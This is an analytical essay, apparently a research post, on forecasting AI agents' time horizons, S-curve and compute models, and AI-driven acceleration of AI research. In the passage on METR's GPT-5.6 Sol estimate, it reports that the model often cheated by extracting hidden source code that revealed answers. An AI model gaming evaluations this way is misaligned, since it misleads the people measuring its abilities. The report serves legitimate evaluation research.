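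Reasoning training removed this self-conditioning effect. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Size and reasoning therefore fixed different faults. Larger models handled long text better, while reasoning training made models ignore their own mistakes. Gains can more than multiply when improvements fix different faults. But removing the old answers from the prompt, which a scaffold can do, also reduced self-conditioning in models without reasoning. A better scaffold and reasoning training are therefore substitutes for fixing this fault.

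*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) gives the best-known version of the independence assumption for realistic tasks. It measures tasks in minutes of human work instead of steps and assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute. An agent with a one-hour half-life would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't complete a two-day task just by doing the same again. The same assumption makes the 80% horizon ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which was close enough to 32% given the noise.

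In February 2026 Ord abandoned the constant rate, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more general curve:

P = e^(−(t/s)^k)

P is the chance of completing a task of length t, and s sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon would be only 15% of the 50% horizon. Over the years k changed little, and nearly all the improvement came from lower failure rates throughout the task.

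But a falling failure rate across a set of tasks doesn't mean the rate falls within any one of them. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half have one of 1,000 minutes. Agents would complete about 75% of 10-minute tasks and 62% of 20-minute tasks. The failure rate would appear to fall from 25% of attempts in the first ten minutes to 17% of the remaining attempts in the next ten, even though it is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a success curve with k below 1 is compatible with constant, falling or rising failure rates within tasks.

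Fithian found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated attempts at the same task were unanimous, either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if only task length mattered. Tasks of the same length therefore differ widely in difficulty. If the failure rate were constant throughout each task, succeeding four times at a task would be as hard as succeeding once at a similar task four times as long, so the length at which four attempts all succeed half the time would be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. In METR's data it is about 43%, according to fits that Zhao cites. Under Zhao's model this implies a k of about 1.6, which would mean that the failure rate rises as a task goes on.

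This reading still assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested the equivalent assumption on chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. The reasoning model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when the same steps opened a 48-step task. The share of 48-step attempts that were right to the end was about 50 percentage points below what a constant failure rate would give. Much of the drop in accuracy came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Reasoning training may stop models copying their own errors, but it evidently doesn't make every step of a long task as easy as the first.

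Sinha's formula is therefore useful for predicting the direction of a change in the horizon, but not its exact size. If methods halve the failure rate throughout every task, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(1/k), where k describes how the failure rate changes during a task. The horizon doubles if k is 1, grows about 1.5-fold if k is 1.6, and grows 3.2-fold if k is 0.6. METR's data show only whether an agent finished each task, which isn't enough to determine which figure is right.

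### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

The most explicit claim that steps multiply over time comes from critics of exponential forecasts. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, proposed in February that a model's time horizon is the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Base ability covers pretraining and post-training that doesn't involve reasoning. The reasoning term is zero for a model without reasoning training, or with its reasoning turned off. Each technology follows an S-curve over time, growing almost exponentially at first and levelling off after a turning point. The equation implies that reasoning training multiplies the horizons of weak and strong base models released on the same date by the same factor. Ge and colleagues assumed this without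 testing it, and the failure of reinforcement learning on some base models is evidence against it.

They estimated that base ability passed its turning point on 21 November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. In their account, larger models drove the early growth, reasoning took over as that growth slowed, and progress will level off unless there is another breakthrough.

They also proved a theorem about a simpler case, in which several identical S-curves with evenly spaced turning points multiply together. The product first grows exponentially. Between the first and last turning points, its growth slows as one curve after another levels off. By the last turning point it has reached at least a quarter of its ceiling, so at most a fourfold gain remains.

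Three curves with turning points at times 4, 8 and 12 can be written as S(x − 4), S(x − 8) and S(x − 12), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Each curve's proportional growth rate starts near 1, is 0.5 at its turning point and then falls towards zero. The proportional growth rate of the product of the three curves is the sum of their rates, so it starts near 3 and drops by about 1 each time a curve levels off.

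This product is a poor model of separate inventions because each of the three technologies contributes its fastest growth at the beginning, even if nobody has invented it yet. The product's growth rate can only fall, whereas the time horizons METR measured grew faster after 2024 than before.

A factor of the form 1 + g × S(x) instead starts at 1, so it has no effect until the technology arrives, and ends at 1 + g. The reasoning term in Ge's fitted equation has this form. The table compares the growth rates when g is 9, so that each technology eventually multiplies ability by 10. The turning points are the same as before, and in the last column another technology follows every four units of time.

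| Time | Three S-curves | Three factors of 1 + 9S | A new factor every 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 14 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

In the last column, the growth rate settles between about 0.53 and 0.62, which would look like a straight line on a logarithmic chart with ordinary scatter. Each technology levels off, yet the total keeps growing exponentially. This steadiness depends on new technologies arriving regularly and being about equally powerful. At time 10, an observer could not tell from the growth rate whether another one was coming. Ge and colleagues recognise this, and suggest reading METR's forecast as a prediction that breakthroughs will continue.

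### How well do the S-curves fit?

Ge and colleagues fitted their equation to the 15 models that METR labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their equation uses six constants to describe the trend, while METR's straight line on a logarithmic chart uses two. They measured each curve's error on the same models they used to fit it, which favours curves with more constants.

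Both turning points also fall where the data run out. The last of the 15 models that clearly had no reasoning training, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was released a month before the estimated turning point for base ability. The turning point for reasoning comes more than six months after the last model of any kind in the data. Both dates therefore depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curves.

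They also fitted a single S-curve, without separating base ability from reasoning, and put its turning point at 6 June 2025. These are the average squared errors for the main curves:

| Curve | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 |

These errors are calculated from the horizons themselves, not their logarithms, so the newest models dominate the total. A prediction that misses GPT-5's 137-minute horizon by 10% adds about 190 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting zero for GPT-4 instead of 5.4 minutes adds only 29. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-4 error would be infinite and the GPT-5 error very small.

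The newest horizons are also the least certain. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 of METR's original tasks take people between one and four hours, and that range largely determined the scores of the leading models of 2025. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that the newest models' horizons change the most with the choice of success curve.

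The table also compares curves that were fitted to different quantities. METR's exponential is a limiting case of the last curve, in which reasoning has no effect, so the last curve should fit at least as well. The last curve's error is more than eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted it to success on individual tasks, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues fitted the single S-curve directly to the quantity in the table, which gave it an advantage over all the others. They concede that the comparison is unfair and say they aren't offering a rigorous forecast, but the version they presented at a machine-learning conference has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

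METR doesn't use an S-curve because it has seen no evidence of slowing, and because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. The original paper by Kwa and colleagues added that extra constants would overfit a record of only 12 models. These are good reasons not to forecast a particular ceiling, but they don't rule one out. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an analysis of the enlarged set of tasks, found that four trends, including one that levels off, fitted about equally well but give very different forecasts.

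The absence of slowing counts more against the single S-curve, which should have been slowing by mid-2025. An S-curve's proportional growth rate at its turning point is half its initial rate, so the doubling time should have been twice as long as at the start and still increasing. METR's January 2026 update shows no such lengthening.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, asks people who predict a plateau to model its causes, such as the growth of datacentres and the speed of algorithmic progress. Ge's equation does this only partly. It includes two technologies, but each depends only on time, with no term for compute, data or research effort.

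### The ceilings and later measurements

The single S-curve has a ceiling that later results can test. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, here June 2025. *tdko's shortform* reports METR's estimates of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released that April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. Doubling these figures gives a ceiling between about 3 hours and 3 hours 40 minutes.

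METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Ge and colleagues did not include, was already 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 95% interval began at 1 hour 49 minutes, so it alone couldn't rule out the ceiling. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated about 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. METR doesn't consider that figure robust because the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed an answer. The estimate counts cheating attempts as failures. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270.

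Part of the increase comes from METR's change of tasks in January, which raised GPT-5's estimate by a little over half. Raising the single S-curve's ceiling by the same proportion would still leave it below six hours. The central estimates for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol are about twice that, and METR's November estimate for the leading models was about a working week. The curve's prediction of a plateau has therefore failed.

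The equation with separate base and reasoning terms is harder to reject, because it follows METR's exponential until about July 2026. Doubling GPT-5's August 2025 horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes every seven months gives about 7 hours by July 2026. The reasoning factor can at most double after its turning point, so with base ability nearly flat, a rough ceiling for the horizon is 14 hours. A working week is almost three times as long. The new tasks make this comparison inexact, but the result is what we would expect from continued growth, not from growth that had begun to level off.

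Base ability also seems to have kept rising. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, from September 2026, describes 37 benchmarks on which models had to answer without written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. An S-curve gains half its height after its turning point, so these scores don't disprove a turning point in November 2024, but they are hard to reconcile with base ability having stopped growing. Reasoning training may also have improved the answers that models give without reasoning, in which case the equation's two factors are not separate technologies.

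## What does each view predict about future progress?

Someone who expects smooth progress can forecast it by extending two growth rates, one for training compute and one for the efficiency of methods. Aschenbrenner did this to estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, and past results show roughly how much capability that growth adds. Someone who expects steps also has to predict when the next important method will arrive and how much it will add.

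### If new methods arrive at random

Suppose all gains in efficiency come from methods that each multiply effective compute by ten, and that these arrive at random, once every two years on average. Four years then bring two on average. The chance of exactly k arrivals is e^(−2) × 2^k / k!, which gives:

| New methods in four years | Chance | Gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | None |
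| 1 | 27% | 10-fold |
| 2 | 27% | 100-fold |
| 3 | 18% | 1,000-fold |
| 4 or more | 14% | 10,000-fold or more |

A smooth forecast with the same average rate would give a 100-fold gain over four years. That is a sensible central guess, but it leaves out the 14% chance of no gain in that time.

The average rate is uncertain. If the transformer, training on human feedback and test-time compute count as three such methods in the decade to 2026, the 95% range for the underlying rate runs from about one a year to one every 16 years. New methods may also not arrive at random, because researchers probably search harder for a new approach when the old one stops producing gains. Long gaps would then be rarer than in the table.

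The uncertainty shrinks if the same average progress comes from smaller and more frequent methods:

| Gain from each method | Average number in four years | 95% range for the total gain | Chance of a year with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2 | None to 100,000-fold | 61% |
| 1.26-fold | 20 | 16-fold to 800-fold | 0.7% |
| 1.023-fold | 200 | 54-fold to 190-fold | Practically zero |

In the last row, a forecaster who counts inventions and one who extends a straight line would make almost the same predictions, and the past record would fit both. A large new method can also look like a series of small ones, as the transformer did. The two views imply different odds only for a long stall or a sudden jump, and a few years of data offer few chances to observe either.

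### What a slowdown in compute would do

Growth in compute is easier to forecast than invention, because companies plan their spending years ahead. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, linked it to time horizons with two equations:

- Y = F(A × C), where Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of methods and F is an unknown function
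- dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments, and β and λ are positive constants

The second equation makes each proportional gain in efficiency harder to find than the last, so efficiency keeps growing only if experimental compute does. After a while, its growth rate settles at λ/β times that of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, the result is:

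growth rate of Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × g

Here γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute when methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimated it at about 0.45, so ten times the compute would lengthen the horizon 2.8-fold. They treated the whole coefficient of g as constant because compute and horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of the horizon, lengthening its doubling time from seven months to fourteen.

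They checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in compute but little in method. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, though the line flattened slightly at the top. Two families are limited evidence, and the team inferred Qwen's horizons from other benchmarks.

Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, a one-month horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. A one-month horizon at 80% success would arrive seven years later than on the simple trend. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If the flattening in the paper's test is real, the delays are longer still, and a one-week horizon would slip by seven years instead of two.

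METR's November figure of about a working week already exceeds this forecast. Even if horizons had kept doubling every seven months from GPT-5 in August 2025, they wouldn't have reached 40 hours until between September 2027 and January 2028, depending on which of METR's estimates for GPT-5 one uses. The forecast probably went wrong by assuming a constant multiplier between compute growth and horizon growth. From 2024, horizons grew about tenfold a year while, as far as anyone could tell, compute kept growing at its old pace. *METR Time Horizons* concluded that a discovery such as large-scale reinforcement learning can raise capability using only a fraction of total training compute. A slowdown in compute could still slow progress in proportion, but from a faster starting rate. Anyone who forecasts with a constant multiplier is also predicting that no further discovery will change it, as well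 as predicting how compute will grow.

### Two forecasts from early 2026

The same post predicted that the fast pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute and could no longer grow faster than the whole budget. In the post's scenario, doubling times would return to seven months in 2027. Two years at 3.5 months would still have left horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been, a large jump in level spread over that period.

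The 50% horizon shows no such slowdown so far. It rose from 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to about 40 hours a year later, which is nearly three doublings, or about one every four months. This estimate is rough because of the new tasks and the wide uncertainty interval for Opus 4.5, but a return to seven-month doublings would have given only about 17 hours.

The prediction looks better on stricter measures. Commenters on the post pointed out that the horizon at 80% success rose quickly as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, then returned to its earlier slope, at a higher level, after o3. Opus 4.6 was on that slower line, even though its horizon at 50% success had attracted attention. OpenAI's workplace data similarly show rapid growth at 50% and little at 80%. It is too early to call the forecast wrong, since it runs to the end of 2027.

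Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, instead forecast too little progress and then perhaps overcorrected. In January, Cotra predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, after METR's noisy estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative. Cotra also looked at individual tasks. Of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Agents had also built a C compiler and other precisely specified programs that would take people weeks or months.

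In March, Cotra raised her guess for the end of 2026 to over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. The November figure of a working week is near the top of her January range and well below her March guess. The January forecast, which extended the trend with a small upward adjustment, was too low, while the March forecast, revised after one striking model, seems to have been too high. However, METR's newer, more open-ended tasks may be harder than the ones Cotra had in mind, in which case the March guess was better than this comparison suggests.

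The March essay also gives a reason why horizons could jump without a matching jump in ability. Unlike a one-hour debugging job, which is hard to divide, a year-long software project is mostly a collection of jobs lasting a few weeks. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage the project while others did the pieces, and the team could keep working on projects of almost any length. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because people on long projects rely on a shared understanding they never write down.

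### METR's estimate for Anthropic

All these forecasts take the speed of research as given, but if AI speeds up research, progress makes further progress faster. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed attempt to measure this effect. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

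They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the published evidence is a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's capability index (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the index gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4, either because the index had understated the capability of Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

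METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI's help alone would raise it to about 1.7 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had influenced the first part of the speed-up in late 2025. People still did the most important work, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

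Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to avoid helping competitors. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The reasons for the 80% figure were also redacted, so readers must trust it as an informed judgement. The faster growth of the index has more support, including from Anthropic's own figures. The company said publicly in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

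Telling a one-off jump from a lasting increase in the rate of progress also requires private data. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone would fit a one-off jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after. Scores from unreleased models continue at the faster rate, so a lasting increase fits better. Most forecasters had not expected this increase. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted an AI speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

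### How much faster must researchers be working?

For overall progress to double in speed, researchers must work much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) supposes that training compute and better methods each used to add half an order of magnitude to effective compute every year, for a total of one. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling that total requires methods to add one and a half orders of magnitude a year, three times their old rate.

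Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty and estimates four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. That raises Cotra's estimate to about tenfold, close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally reported.

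Other estimates from 2026 are much lower:

- In a survey whose participants included its own staff, METR (2026) found that people thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026 and expected it to reach 2.5 times a year later. METR gave reasons to suspect that even these answers were too high.
- Kwa (2026) calculated an uplift of more than twofold from coding agents alone, because Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.
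- Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered a fourfold speed-up of all research labour very unlikely.

The survey covered different people, and Anthropic's staff use stronger internal models, so a tenfold speedup is still possible. But the gap is a reason for caution about METR's attribution. If researchers are working only three times as fast, reversing Cotra's arithmetic implies that methods are improving about 1.7 times as fast as before (the square root of three) and that overall progress is about 1.4 times as fast. The rest of the doubling would then need another explanation.

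### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) lists as a main finding that Google DeepMind had seen "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

The company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different view in an interview published on 29 November. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and faster launches. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that AI was helping to design models, tune settings, generate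 training data and find bugs, but that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs by itself.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. AI can make coding or debugging several times faster without speeding up the whole process much, if people spend most of their time waiting for training runs or deciding what to try. The October finding also covers the first of the four releases, so the situation may have changed a little by the end of November. More frequent releases are weak evidence of faster improvement, since a company can divide the same gain among more releases. The interview included no measured rate, so it is weak evidence against the October finding.

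Anthropic may therefore have sped up while Google had not. METR's lower figure of 1.4 across all developers would fit that.

### Acceleration without a step

Feedback from AI research can bend a curve upward even if no single model or method stands out. Imagine a capability index that rises 10 points a year, and suppose that every 10 points gained makes AI researchers 20% faster. Each small improvement slightly shortens the wait for the next. The last column adds a drag, in which every 10 points also makes further progress 10% harder:

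| Years | No feedback | Feedback of 20% | Feedback of 20%, drag of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 22 |
| 3 | 30 | 43 | 35 |
| 4 | 40 | 72 | 49 |
| 5 | 50 | 133 | 66 |

In the third column, progress is more than five times as fast in the fifth year as in the first, though the curve is smooth and nothing special happens in any year. Someone who saw only the first and last years would probably suspect a breakthrough. In the first two years, ordinary variation between models could hide the feedback entirely.

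Taken literally, the formula behind the third column reaches infinity after about five and a half years, so it must stop holding before then. The outcome depends on how the two percentages compare. If progress became 20% harder with every 10 points, the added difficulty would cancel the feedback, and the index would keep rising by 10 points a year even if a company had automated most of its research.

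This third kind of compounding doesn't fit either view neatly. Unlike the steps view, it doesn't require anyone to forecast a new method. But extending a straight line through past data doesn't work either, because the rate of progress depends on how capable the models have become.

### The AI Futures Project's update

METR's figures had their largest effect on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), posted five days after METR's assessment, uses an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 times, which puts the world five months ahead of that scenario. The group's main milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than have the world's best human team without any AI. In August the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave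 it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

They tried several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight line through AI's "research taste", roughly its judgement about what to try | July or September 2027 |
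| Exponential growth in the labour speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much each index point adds to the speed-up | July or December 2027 |
| A simple feedback model by Tom Davidson | During 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that reach 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them draw on METR's assessment, Anthropic's internal data or the impressions of Anthropic's staff. An error in one of these sources would shift several dates together. Davidson's model also assumes the disputed claim that better software alone can set off runaway progress.

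The full model deserves the most suspicion. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November 2026. Keeping only the runs that reach that speed-up treats an uncertain estimate as an exact observation and bases the forecast on a small, unusually fast minority of runs. If METR's findings were five times as likely in a world with the speed-up as in one without it, a 4% chance would rise to only about 17%. The findings would have to be 24 times as likely to raise it to 50%. The model's 4% may have been a mistake, but Lifland and colleagues looked for its faults and reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong, which makes the same model's dates hard to trust. They also say that they wrote quickly and may have made errors.

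If the pace were 1.3 times the old one, which is within METR's range, and AI caused 80% of the increase, the AI-driven speed-up would be about 1.24. That is within the range Greenblatt had expected, so most of the reason for moving the forecasts would disappear. The measurement also covers only one company, about one year, and tasks with clear answers, which are very unlike the task of choosing which research problems are worth solving.

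The strongest objection is that compute limits progress. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, experiments limit research, so faster thinking adds nothing and software alone can't drive self-improvement. METR's finding counts against this extreme version, because Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute. A milder version could still be true, in which researchers who suddenly work much faster may first use up the ideas that need little compute to test, and then have to wait for chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis. If Anthropic's rate of progress fell back during 2027 while AI took over more of its research, that would favour the compute-limited view. If the rate kept rising without faster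 growth in compute, that would be hard to explain without feedback.
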